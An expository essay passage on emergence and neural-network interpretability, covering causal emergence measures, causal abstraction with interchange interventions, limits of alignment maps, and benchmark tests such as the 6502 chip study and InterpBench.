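In the four-state system, the experimenter sees each state a quarter of the time overall, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. After setting the system to state 1, 2 or 3, there are three equally likely results, or $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. After setting it to state 4, there is no uncertainty. So

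$$EI = 2 - \frac{3 \times 1.58 + 0}{4} \approx 0.81 \text{ bits}$$

For the grouped system, the experimenter sets $A$ and $B$ equally often. Overall, the two results are equally common, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and each setting has only one possible result:

$$EI = 1 - 0 = 1 \text{ bit}$$

The grouped description gains 0.19 bits, which Hoel calls causal emergence. He explains such gains by splitting effective information into size, the number of bits it takes to name a state, and effectiveness, the fraction of those bits that survive. The ungrouped system has a size of 2 bits and an effectiveness of about 0.41. Grouping halves the size but raises the effectiveness to 1. In Hoel's own example, seven states move at random among themselves and an eighth stays put. Its effective information is 0.55 bits ungrouped and 1 bit grouped.

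Much of this quantifies Yablo's proportionality. State 1 guarantees that the system will be in $A$ next, but so do states 2 and 3, just as the pigeon would have pecked at crimson as well as scarlet.

The gain doesn't require randomness. Hoel describes a deterministic network of six logic gates in which many of the 64 states lead to the same next state, making it hard to infer the cause from the effect. Its effective information is 2.43 bits, and grouping raises it to 3 bits. This matters for trained networks, which also compute without noise and map many different activations to the same output.

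### Where does the extra information come from?

The most serious objection is to using all states equally often. In the grouped experiment, the experimenter chooses $B$ half the time, which means setting state 4 half the time and each of the other states one-sixth of the time. If we do the same in the ungrouped system, its effective information is $1.79 - 0.79 = 1$ bit, and the grouped description loses its advantage. If we instead match the grouped experiment to the ungrouped one, by choosing $A$ three-quarters of the time and $B$ a quarter of the time, the grouped system also has only 0.81 bits.

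In general, when the interventions match, merging states can never increase the information that effects carry about causes. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) tested many measures and ways of choosing interventions. It found causal emergence in every combination it tested except effective information with the states weighted by how often they naturally occur.

Hoel defends equal weighting by comparing it to a randomised trial, in which the experimenter assigns the treatments so that their natural frequency doesn't affect the result. He also compares a system to a communication channel. How much a telephone line transmits depends on how well the sender encodes the messages, and a higher-level description is like a better code. The comparison is helpful, but it supports a weaker conclusion than his title suggests. The four-state system can transmit at most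 1 bit, whichever description is used, and someone working only with the four states can reach that limit by putting the system in state 4 half the time.

Hoel defines setting a system to a group as an average over setting it to each member. In 2022, Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee raised another objection, that this definition makes higher-level interventions ambiguous. If we change the example so that state 3 moves to state 4 one time in ten, setting the system to $A$ has no chance of leading to $B$ through state 1 or 2, but a 10% chance through state 3. The average, 3.3%, is not the correct probability for any of the three states. Yet grouping them still raises the effective information from 0.73 bits to 0.89.

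Joe Dewhurst argued in 2021 that the measure supports only an epistemic kind of emergence, concerning what we can learn from an intervention. The matched experiments support his view because they all use the same system and change only the choice of settings.

*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) revises the theory. Hoel agrees that the theory shouldn't depend on equal weighting, though he still recommends it. The new version starts from two ideas he finds in more than a dozen measures of causation: how reliably a cause produces its effect, and how far the effect depends on that cause. In one form, the resulting score is effectiveness without size. Hoel also discards groupings that fail a test of consistency with the lower level, which should exclude many cases like the leaking one.

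In the revised theory, several levels can contribute causally, not just a single best one. In the original four-state system, merging states 1 and 2 raises the score from 0.41 to 0.58, and adding state 3 to the merged group raises it to 1. The first merger therefore contributes 0.17 and the second 0.42. Hoel thinks this deals better with the exclusion argument, because the higher levels add to the causal contribution of the lowest level without overriding it.

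The gain now survives when the interventions match, but it comes from having fewer states to tell apart. With $A$ chosen three-quarters of the time, both descriptions carry the same 0.81 bits. The score divides this by 2 for the four states and by 1 for the two groups, so it doubles. A reductionist could fairly say that no causal power has appeared. But proportionality favors descriptions with fewer irrelevant distinctions, so the score may be a reasonable measure of how well a description fits a cause, even if it doesn't measure extra causation.

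The modular addition network is another example of this. If we choose all 12,769 pairs equally often, the answers carry $\log_2 113 \approx 6.82$ bits about the pairs. If we group the pairs by their sum modulo 113 and choose the sums equally often, we again get 6.82 bits, because every sum has the same number of pairs. By the original measure, the sum adds nothing, even though it alone determines the answer. If we divide by the number of bits needed to name a cause, much as the revised measure does, the score rises from 0.5 for pairs to 1 for sums.

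Either measure would be much harder to calculate for the inside of a large network. There are 15 ways to group four states and 4,140 ways to group eight, and a layer of 512 neurons would have $2^{512}$ states even if each neuron could only be on or off. Hoel describes shortcuts that avoid a full search. He lists applications to cellular automata, brain scans and gene networks. Some of these use trained neural networks, but only as tools for detecting emergence in other systems.

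### Informational, causal and computational closure

Rosas and colleagues model emergence on software. When a computer runs the command `c = a + b`, the value of `c` depends on `a` and `b`, not on the spins of the electrons in the computer's transistors. They ask when a system that nobody programmed has a level like software, and give three definitions. Let $X$ be the detailed process and $Z$ the coarse-grained one.

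$Z$ has informational closure if knowing the details doesn't improve our predictions of $Z$. In terms of mutual information, which measures how much one thing tells us about another,

$$I(Z_{\text{past}}; Z_{\text{future}}) = I(X_{\text{past}}; Z_{\text{future}})$$

Grouping states 1 to 3 together passes this test. Grouping states 3 and 4 together fails, because knowing that the system is in state 4 lets someone predict the next group with certainty, and knowing only the group doesn't.

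To test for causal closure, we sort the past in two ways. We first sort the detailed histories, grouping those that give the same probabilities for the future of $Z$. These classes capture every difference that matters to $Z$'s future. Then we sort the histories of $Z$ by the same rule, without looking at the details. If the two sets of classes correspond one to one, the history of $Z$ already contains every difference that matters to its future, so acting on $Z$ alone gives us as much control over that future as acting on the details would. In the gas, choosing which 30 molecules go on the left gives us no more control over the later numbers than putting any 30 there. Rosas and colleagues add that this guarantee holds only if we have observed the whole system. Otherwise, the classes are the best available guess about the causes.

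To define computational closure, we treat the classes of histories as the states of a simple machine, which moves from one state to another as new data arrive. The detailed process and the coarse-grained process $Z$ each have such a machine. $Z$ has computational closure if we can get its machine by merging states of the detailed machine. In that case, we can find the higher-level theory by simplifying the lower-level one.

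Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent. When $Z$ depends only on the present state of $X$, either implies computational closure. The reverse doesn't hold, because a merged machine can be consistent with the detailed one and still lack some distinction that helps predict the future of $Z$.

Closure suits the question about explanation better than effective information does. Whether a grouping is lumpable, in the sense defined earlier, doesn't depend on how often anyone chooses each state, and lumpability directly implies that we can ignore the details. But closure is too easy to achieve. Putting every state into a single group is perfectly closed but uninformative. A source of pure noise inside the system is also closed, because nothing helps to predict it. Rosas and colleagues exclude such cases by looking at the machines, which have only one state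 in both examples.

Hoel makes the related complaint that closure identifies valid descriptions but doesn't measure what they contribute. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across the sciences, finds it unclear how the three closures relate to the idea that something emergent should be new. Novelty may not matter much for explanations of networks, because a closed description would still let us predict the network without the details even if someone could have guessed its variables in advance.

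Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that their machines are difficult to estimate for large systems. Their definitions are also exact, while a trained network will usually have some activity that a higher-level description doesn't capture, like the 5% of variance that the five cosines don't explain. Neural network researchers therefore tend to propose a simple model and check whether the effects of intervening on it match those of intervening on the network.

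### Abilities that appear suddenly

In discussions of language models, "emergence" usually means that larger models have an ability that smaller models lack, a definition from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022). For instance, the smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost no short arithmetic problems right, and accuracy rose sharply once the model had 13 billion weights. Wei and colleagues borrowed the idea from Anderson, but a sudden rise in a test score is not evidence about symmetry or about which concepts we need to explain a model.

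Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its score is $p^5$. As $p$ rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.65, 0.8 and 0.95, the score goes from 3% to 12%, 33% and 77%. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic answers, the improvement across the GPT-3 models became smooth and predictable.

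This explains the shape of the curve, but the jump still matters because someone who needs the correct total gets little benefit from an answer with four correct tokens out of five. We also can't tell from either kind of curve how the model does arithmetic. The model could change algorithms while the curve stays smooth, or the same algorithm could improve gradually and still produce a sharp curve.

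Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, set a requirement closer to the older meaning of emergence. To call an ability emergent, they require a new, reduced description in which a few variables replace the many in the detailed mechanism. A higher score in a larger model is not evidence of such a description, even if the increase is sudden.

The modular addition network fits both meanings of emergence, since its accuracy rose suddenly and a few frequencies account for most of what it does. Those frequencies would describe the finished network just as well if its accuracy had risen gradually.

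## A formal test: does the simple model match the network under intervention?

The clock and pizza algorithms give the same answers by different methods, so we can't tell from a network's answers alone which one it uses. We have to change something inside the network and see whether the algorithm predicts the result. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such predictions count as a match between a simple model and a detailed one.

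Rubenstein and colleagues gave a general definition of this match in 2017. Beckers and Halpern added a stricter one in 2019, in which each variable of the simple model corresponds to its own group of variables in the detailed model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extended the theory to quantities spread over overlapping sets of neurons. The simple model can be any algorithm, because *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that every algorithm can be written as a causal model. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for calculating each one from the others.

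### Moving a sum from one run to another

Suppose a network adds three whole numbers, and someone proposes that it starts by adding the first two. Their simple model has one intermediate variable, $S$:

$$S = a + b, \qquad \text{output} = S + c$$

We can't tell from the network's answers whether it does this or starts with $b + c$, since both give the same total. An interchange intervention can distinguish between the two. We run the network on a base input, say (1, 2, 3), and it outputs 6. We run it on a source input, say (4, 6, 8), and it outputs 18. Then we run the base input again, but partway through we replace the internal state that supposedly holds $S$ with the corresponding state from the source run.

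In the simple model, this swap changes $S$ from 3 to 10 and leaves $c$ at 3, so the model predicts an output of 13. That is the wrong answer to both sums, and we would not expect the network to produce it unless the state played the same role as $S$. An output of 9 would suggest that the state holds only $a$, because 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. An output of 15 would suggest that it holds $b + c$, and 18 would suggest that it already holds the final answer. If the output stayed at 6, the state would seem to have no effect.

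A single match could be a coincidence, so researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the simple model predicts. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ways to choose a base and a source. A state that holds $S$ scores 100%. A state that holds only $a$ matches the prediction when $b$ is the same in both inputs, so it scores 10%. A state with no effect scores 6.7%, because $a + b$ is sometimes the same in both inputs. On a task with two possible answers, a state with no effect could score about 50%, so a score of 60% would be very weak evidence for the simple model.

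### The condition in symbols

The full condition covers the whole state of the simple model as well as its output. Let $\tau$ be a map, such as a coarse-graining, that translates states of the network into states of the simple model. Let $\omega$ translate interventions in the same way. If $N_i$ is the state the network ends up in after intervention $i$, and $A_{\omega(i)}$ is the state of the simple model after the corresponding intervention, the condition is

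$$\tau(N_i) = A_{\omega(i)}$$

for every intervention that $\omega$ covers. In words, we can intervene on the network and translate the result upward, or translate the intervention first and carry it out on the simple model, and we get the same state either way.

We can check this on a network that adds three numbers using two hidden neurons:

$$n_1 = 0.6\,S + 0.8\,c, \qquad n_2 = 0.8\,S - 0.6\,c, \qquad \text{output} = 1.4\,n_1 + 0.2\,n_2$$

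Neither neuron holds $S$. The base input gives activations of 4.2 and 0.6, and the source input gives 12.4 and 3.2. The simple model predicts an output of 13, but copying only the first neuron's activation from source to base produces 17.48, and copying only the second's produces 6.52.

But the two neurons together do contain $S$, since $S = 0.6\,n_1 + 0.8\,n_2$ and $c = 0.8\,n_1 - 0.6\,n_2$. To swap $S$ without changing $c$, we convert the activations into $S = 3$ and $c = 3$, change $S$ to 10, and convert back. This gives activations of 8.4 and 6.2, and the network outputs $1.4 \times 8.4 + 0.2 \times 6.2 = 13$.

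It is easy to propose a simple model that fails this condition. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers:

$$\text{output} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)\right]$$

For the inputs 7 and 3, the neurons have activations of 4, 0 and 10, and half their total is 7. To simplify the network, the researchers drop the third neuron, merge the other two into one variable, and reduce that variable to two values that show which input is larger. The resulting model checks which input is larger and outputs it.

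They present this model as an abstraction of the network, but it fails when we intervene on the merged variable. Suppose we take the activations 4 and 0 from the run on 7 and 3 and insert them into the run on 5 and 2. The first number is larger in both runs, so the simple model predicts 5. The network outputs half of 4 + 0 + 5 + 2, which is 5.5, because it uses the size of the difference, while the simple model keeps only the sign. A model with the variable $D = |x_1 - x_2|$ and the output $\frac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2 + D)$ passes the test. Both models give the right answer for every input, so we need the intervention to find out that the middle step represents the difference rather than just which number is larger.

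The researchers themselves compare merging values to Yablo's example of the pigeon. In Yablo's terms, "which is larger" is too general, like "coloured".

Large networks rarely meet the condition exactly, so researchers usually accept an approximate match. They must decide which interventions to test, how to measure a mismatch, and whether to report the average or the worst case. An interchange intervention accuracy of 99% is an average, and the failures may be concentrated in the rare cases that most need explaining.

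### Searching for S across thousands of neurons

We set the coefficients in the two-neuron network to 0.6 and 0.8 ourselves. In a trained network, the corresponding coefficients are unknown. Distributed alignment search, which several of the same researchers introduced separately, finds them by training.

The researcher chooses a simple model, a layer, and the number of dimensions that $S$ may occupy, say $k$. The search then adjusts an orthogonal matrix $W$, which rotates or reflects a list of activations without stretching it. For each pair of inputs, a program does the following:

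1. It records the layer's activations on the base and the source, and multiplies both lists by $W$.
2. It replaces the first $k$ numbers in the base list with those from the source list.
3. It undoes the rotation, puts the result back into the network, and lets the network finish.
4. It compares the network's output with the simple model's prediction, and adjusts $W$ to make the predicted output more likely.

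The network's weights never change. After many repetitions, the researcher measures interchange intervention accuracy on pairs the search hasn't used. For the two-neuron network with $k = 1$, the search has only one angle to find, and only the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives a perfect score.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a task about four shapes. The network must determine whether the relation between the first two shapes, same or different, also holds between the last two. The obvious algorithm compares each pair separately and then compares the results. When the researchers set the weights by hand to implement it, they could verify the match on all 81 inputs, all 6,561 swaps for each single comparison, and all 531,441 swaps of both comparisons. When they trained the network instead, they could not tell from its weights whether it used the algorithm, but the search found a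 rotation that revealed that it did.

Both sides of the dispute can cite a successful search. A reductionist can point out that it defines $S$ in terms of neurons, with every coefficient written out. An anti-reductionist can reply that the search found those coefficients only because the researcher supplied the concept $a + b$, which determined the target output for every swap. Geiger and colleagues claim only that low-level explanations don't give people an understanding of the principles behind a network's behaviour.

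*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) calls this approach concept-based interpretability, because the researcher starts with a concept and looks for parts of the network that correspond to it. In reverse engineering, the researcher starts with the parts and asks what they do. Starting with a concept produces a precise hypothesis, but the search selects for any change that produces the predicted output, whatever the reason.

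### Almost any algorithm can match almost any network

The matrix $W$ is an example of an alignment map, a reversible translation from a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for the variables of the simple model. Nothing in the theory requires the translation to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if it can take any form, the test is close to empty. For any network and any algorithm for the same task, some alignment map makes the network pass every interchange intervention, provided that

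1. the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are,
2. no two inputs lead to the same state at any layer,
3. at every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it,
4. the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables with at least one to spare in each layer, and
5. the network solves the task.

The result depends heavily on the second assumption. Our two-neuron network violates it, because the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) produce identical activations. The sum $b + c$ is 5 for the first input and 4 for the second, so no map of any kind could recover it from those neurons. We can therefore rule out some algorithms for a network that discards information. But transformers tend to keep information. Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random weights meets the second assumption with probability 1 if we ignore rounding.

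The map in their proof works roughly like a lookup table. The state identifies the input, so the map can calculate every variable in the algorithm from the state. After a swap, the map can look up what the algorithm would output and supply a state that makes the network output the same thing. There are always enough states, because there are only countably many cases to cover and a continuum of states leads to each output. The researchers call this a form of extreme overfitting.

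A proof that such maps exist doesn't mean anyone could find one, so they also trained some. They compared three kinds of map. The first could only select neurons, the second was an orthogonal matrix, and the third was a reversible neural network called a RevNet.

One experiment used a numerical version of the four-shapes task and a network with three layers of 16 neurons, which got over 99% of the answers right. Whether the network seemed to have finished with the separate comparisons by the third layer depended on the choice of map. With orthogonal matrices, the algorithm that compares both pairs matched well in the early layers and much less well in the third. With a ten-layer RevNet as the map, it matched nearly perfectly in every layer. In a network with random weights, the most complex maps scored over 80%, while guessing would score about 50%.

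Another experiment used Pythia, a family of open language models. In a typical sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. If we replace that variable's value with the one from a sentence where the giver was named first, the algorithm outputs "Kristi", even though Kristi is the giver.

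With a RevNet as the map, Sutter and colleagues got a perfect score on models with random weights, at every size from 31 million to 410 million weights. The two smallest models could not do the task even after full training, but they still found a match, weaker than the one before training. The largest model started to learn the task about 3,000 steps into training, yet an eight-layer RevNet matched it nearly perfectly from the start of training onward. Simpler RevNets reached that level only later in training, and orthogonal matrices came close only at the end, roughly in line with the model's performance.

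A model with random weights has not learned an algorithm for deciding who gets a mango, so the RevNet must have learned to recognise the pattern and push the model's output towards the right name, using the model mainly as a store of information about the sentence.

In practice, though, the maps could not make every algorithm match the network. The researchers also tried an algorithm that copies the first of the four inputs and does everything else in one step, and its score stayed at around 50% with every map. A RevNet trained on 1.28 million swaps got no more than 55% right, even on those swaps. One trained on only 1,000 got over 99% right, so it could memorise a small set but not learn a general rule.

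The reason seems to be that the network had almost erased the differences that don't matter to the two comparisons. No two of the 1.28 million inputs checked led to the same state, so the first input was still recoverable in principle. But in the third layer, the closest inputs that agreed on both comparisons were only about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for inputs that disagreed on a comparison. Before any processing, the distances were 0.085 and 0.16. So we can learn something about a network from a powerful map's failure, even when its success would be uninformative.

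### Two explanations that pass the same test

Méloux and colleagues raised a related problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). As Sutter and colleagues summarise it, several algorithms can match the same network, and one algorithm can match different parts of that network.

This can happen even with linear maps. Suppose the addition network has three hidden neurons that hold $S$, $c$ and $r$, where $r$ is a spare copy of $a$. The output is still $S + c$, because $r$ has an outgoing weight of zero. In the rival model, the network first calculates $T = b + c$ and then adds $a$.

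An experimenter can compute $T$ from the three neurons as $S + c - r$, which is 5 for the base input and 14 for the source. To change $T$ from 5 to 14 without changing $c$ or $r$, they set $S$ to 12. The network then outputs 12 + 3 = 15, which matches the rival model's prediction of $a + T$ = 1 + 14 = 15. The same method works for every pair of inputs, so the rival model scores 100% even though the network adds $a$ and $b$ first.

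Further interventions on these neurons wouldn't rule out the rival. If we set the idle neuron $r$ to zero, the output stays at 6. According to the rival, $a$ has fallen from 1 to 0 and $T$ has risen from 5 to 6, which leaves the total unchanged. This is consistent, but it describes a change with no effect as two changes that happen to cancel. We prefer $S$ because it gives a simpler account of what the neurons do, but the matching condition doesn't require simplicity.

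In 2024, Makelov and colleagues reported "interpretability illusions", in which a swap changes a network's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway instead of controlling the intended feature. Wu and colleagues replied that these illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that they depend on what we mean by a cause.

### How to make a match harder to get

The obvious remedy is to allow only orthogonal maps, which read and write along the same directions. This excludes the rival's map, which reads $T$ from three neurons but changes only one. If we swap activations along the direction that reads $T$, the network outputs 12 instead of the 15 that the rival predicts, so the rival fails.

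But this depends on the scale of $r$, a neuron that doesn't affect the output. Suppose $r$ stores $100a$ instead of $a$. The direction that reads $T$ is now $(1, 1, -0.01)$, and a swap along it produces an output of 14.9996, which rounds to 15. Rescaling $r$ doesn't change the network's answers, but the rival now passes with an orthogonal map. Weight decay would tend to remove an idle neuron during training, but a language model's residual stream carries plenty of information that any one task doesn't use.

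Restricting the maps also assumes that networks store information in a particular way, and that assumption may be false. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence step by step, use nonlinear representations. The circles that language models use for numbers and months are less of a problem, because a circle lies in a plane and an orthogonal map can swap the whole plane.

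Geiger and colleagues consider a restriction to linear maps too strict and would rather treat each way of dividing up a network as a hypothesis that experiments can falsify. After the 2025 theorem, it is hard to see what experiment could falsify one if the map can be as complex as the researcher likes. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps in the Pythia experiment because the scores from those maps followed the model's progress, but they admit that they can't justify this formally. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that the maps had learned some of the task themselves.

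One could instead allow complex maps and penalise them for their complexity. Researchers had the same debate about probes, which are small networks trained to read a property off another network's activations. A large enough probe can learn to compute the property on its own. Researchers proposed several ways to weigh a probe's accuracy against its size, but never settled on one. The "dilemma" in the paper's title is that alignment maps now raise the same problem.

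A better remedy is to require the map to work on new kinds of input. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the RevNet no longer found a match in the 410-million-weight model with random weights. In the trained model, it still got a perfect score, and the orthogonal map did reasonably well. This is the clearest sign in the paper that the trained model contains something the random one lacks. Testing on new kinds of input also fits the definition of understanding that Sharkey and colleagues use, which includes predicting a network's behaviour on arbitrary inputs.

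The drawback is that someone has to decide what counts as a new kind of input. Testing on new sentences didn't expose the random model, but testing on new names did. A map that works on new names might still fail on longer stories or French sentences. The choice also depends on concepts the researcher already has. For example, separating the names requires knowing which tokens are names, and that information isn't in the network's specification.

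Researchers can also test more than the final output. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component performs, then predicting where and when an intervention should have effects and what it should leave unchanged. In their example from neuroscience, temporarily silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch disrupts the bird's singing at once, but after permanent damage to the region, the singing recovers. Someone who had seen only the first result might have concluded that the region produces the song. In a network, researchers could similarly check that swapping $S$ changes the later quantities that depend on $S$ and no others. This takes more work and requires a simple model detailed enough to make such predictions.

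Finally, one can accept that a network has several correct explanations. This is often harmless. For example, "it compares both pairs, then compares the results" and "it compares the left pair, then does the rest in one step" can both be true, because the second is the first with a variable left out. But $S$ and $T$ disagree about which numbers the network adds first, so accepting both leaves that question unanswered, and the answer can matter in practice. Engineers often prune networks, which means deleting neurons that have little effect on the output. If they deleted $r$, the network would still add correctly and $S$ would still be there, but no map could find $T$.

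## What component-level and hardware-level analysis can and cannot explain

When researchers explain an ordinary trained network, they have no known correct explanation to check theirs against. They can test their methods on a system that people already understand. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik learned this approach from his school mathematics teacher and applied it to a broken transistor radio.

### The radio

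In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) imagines biologists studying a radio as they would study a cell. They buy many identical working radios, sort the hundred or so components by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time to see what stops the music. One laboratory finds that the radio needs a long metal object and names it the Most Important Component. Another finds a radio that works without it but needs a graphite object, which it names the Really Important Component. The laboratories disagree until someone discovers a switch that determines which of the two a radio needs. The objects are presumably aerials for different wavebands, but nobody in the story has the concept of an aerial.

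These biologists could repair a radio with a burnt part, because the part looks and smells different. They would probably fail if several components were badly tuned, because bad tuning doesn't change how the parts look or how they are connected. A neural network is more like the badly tuned radio, because training changes only its weights.

Lazebnik thinks an engineer could fix a broken radio because engineers have a better language for describing devices. A circuit diagram gives the key quantities for each component, and it lets an engineer recognise familiar modules, such as an amplifier, in a device they have never seen. Researchers already have the quantities for a neural network, including every weight, but they mostly lack familiar modules to recognise in it.

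### A chip that runs Donkey Kong

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, carried out a similar test on a real processor, the MOS 6502, which was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. An earlier team had photographed the chip's silicon, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and built a simulation accurate enough to run games. Jonas and Kording used the simulation to run the opening seconds of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and analysed the chip as if it were a brain and the games were its behaviour.

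Computer science students learn the correct explanation of how a processor works. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. It keeps numbers in small stores called registers, and an arithmetic unit adds or subtracts them. The arithmetic unit contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

Jonas and Kording first disabled each transistor in turn, by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while 1,560 were necessary for all three games, 200 for two games and 186 for only one. (These published counts add up to one transistor too many.) The transistors carry out simple functions, such as addition, that are not specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to describe any of them as "Donkey Kong transistors".

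Suppose, for example, that damage to one transistor makes an eight-bit adder lose the carry into the highest bit, which is worth 128. The adder still gets 100 + 20 right, because that sum doesn't need the carry, but it gives 22 instead of 150 for 100 + 50. A game that adds only small numbers while it starts up would still draw its first frame, but one that adds larger numbers might not.

The other methods gave equally misleading or incomplete results:

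- **Tuning.** Neuroscientists often measure how a neuron's firing varies with what an animal sees. A few transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed. Jonas and Kording show five of them, none of which is directly related to brightness.
- **Wiring.** An algorithm sorted the transistors in one region into types by their connections. One type controlled how three registers exchange data with the rest of the chip, but it took someone who already knew the chip to say so. Physically, all the transistors are of one type.
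- **Influence between regions.** Jonas and Kording tested whether past activity in one region helped to predict activity in another. They correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. In Pitfall, they found no effect in the other direction, although there is one.
- **Summary patterns.** They reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns over time. Some closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These are real variables, but they say little about how the chip processes information.

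None of these methods revealed the chip's registers, instructions or programs. One reason is that even starting a game uses many operations at once, so a failure to draw the first frame doesn't show which operation went wrong. Jonas and Kording suggest that disabling transistors would reveal more if the chip repeated a single operation. The methods also relate transistors to things the experimenter has already named, such as a game or the brightness of a pixel, and instructions weren't among them. Finally, the same chip runs all three games because it reads each game's instructions from memory, so the programs aren't in the transistors' wiring.

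### Was the chip a fair test?

The chip has registers and adders because engineers designed them, kept them separate and documented them. Nobody did this for a brain or a trained network. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that we don't know whether a hierarchy of modules can summarise the brain, as it can a processor. If a network has no such hierarchy, a method that finds none is correct.

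The objection also limits what we can conclude about components from the experiment. The wiring diagram contained enough information to run the games, so an engineer with enough time could have found the adders in it. Jonas and Kording conclude that neuroscientists could understand the chip, but not with their current methods. This is a criticism of the methods, so a reductionist can agree with all of it.

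The engineer's prior knowledge still matters when reading the diagram. Jonas and Kording say that if they had known the chip contained adders, they could have searched for them. Someone with that hypothesis could test a suspected register with an interchange intervention. Several arrangements of gates can serve as an adder, so although a reductionist can define an adder as one particular arrangement, recognising all of them requires knowing what addition is.

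### Networks built from known programs

Researchers can get closer to the real problem by choosing a program and building a neural network to carry it out. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that does this without training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations resemble the parts of a transformer. One kind of operation changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP layer does, and the other selects positions and averages their values, as an attention head does. The compiler translates each operation into its own block of weights, assigns the blocks to layers in a workable order and assembles the network.

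One of the programs computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the text "xacx", its outputs at the four positions are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, an MLP layer writes 1 wherever the token is x and 0 elsewhere, and an attention head then averages these numbers over the current and earlier positions. The residual stream has 14 numbers at each position. Twelve encode the input, one records whether the token is x, and one holds the fraction.

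Compiled networks are far tidier than trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero. So they trained new networks to carry out the same programs in a more natural way. They chose in advance which attention head or MLP layer should carry out each part of the program, then adjusted the weights until interchange interventions on those units had the same effects as in the compiled network.

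An earlier form of this training allowed units outside the circuit to affect the output. Suppose the program computes $3x+2$ and the chosen unit holds that value. Two other units hold $x$ and $-x$, and the output is the sum of all three. The network is always right, and every swap of the chosen unit has the predicted effect. But if we take the value of the unit that holds $x$ from a run on 4 and insert it into a run on 1, the output changes from 5 to 8. Gupta and colleagues prevented this by also swapping the units outside the circuit and penalising any change in the output.

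InterpBench now has 86 networks with known circuits, 85 of them based on compiled programs. Replacing a unit's activity with its average changed the output only if the unit was in the circuit, but setting the activity to zero also changed the output for some units outside it. The paper notes that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable, but allows that the circuits may not be entirely correct.

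Gupta and colleagues then used 16 of these networks to compare five automatic methods for finding circuits. They scored each method by how well it separated the connections in the circuit from the rest, with 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. No method was best on every network, but ACDC, which intervenes on connections to find which ones matter, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask that switches off unnecessary parts. A randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. Edge attribution patching estimates the effects of such interventions from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. Its basic version did poorly, but a refined version did about as well as ACDC.

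These scores don't measure how often a method recovers the program, because all five methods return only a set of components or connections. For the network that counts the letter x, a perfect result would include the right MLP layer and head, but someone would still have to work out that the layer detects x and the head takes an average. So a method can identify every component correctly and still leave out the concepts that make up the program.

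Later benchmarks extend the idea. *MIB* (2025) includes a network of this type because its known circuit lets researchers calculate what share of the connections a method reports are real and what share of the real connections it finds. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) adds descriptions of what 163 components in 84 circuits do. Researchers can use these to test whether an AI agent correctly explains a component's role, which is closer to recovering the program than finding connections is.

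Such networks are hard to produce. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) started with 30 more programs, but 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program on new inputs and one program did not compile in time, which left eight. If these eight are the programs that transformers learn most easily, methods may look better on them than they would on the others.

Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on these tiny networks, each with a single algorithm, won't work on large language models. This is plausible but not certain, because the networks had very small gradients, possibly from being trained to perfect scores, and that could explain why some gradient-based methods did badly. Success on these networks is also weak evidence about ordinary networks, since each of these was deliberately made to contain a program that a method could find.

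### One prompt, 80 answers

None of these tests checks the chip's arithmetic. That is usually safe, but the arithmetic sometimes affects what a model writes. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. At a setting called temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable one, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer.

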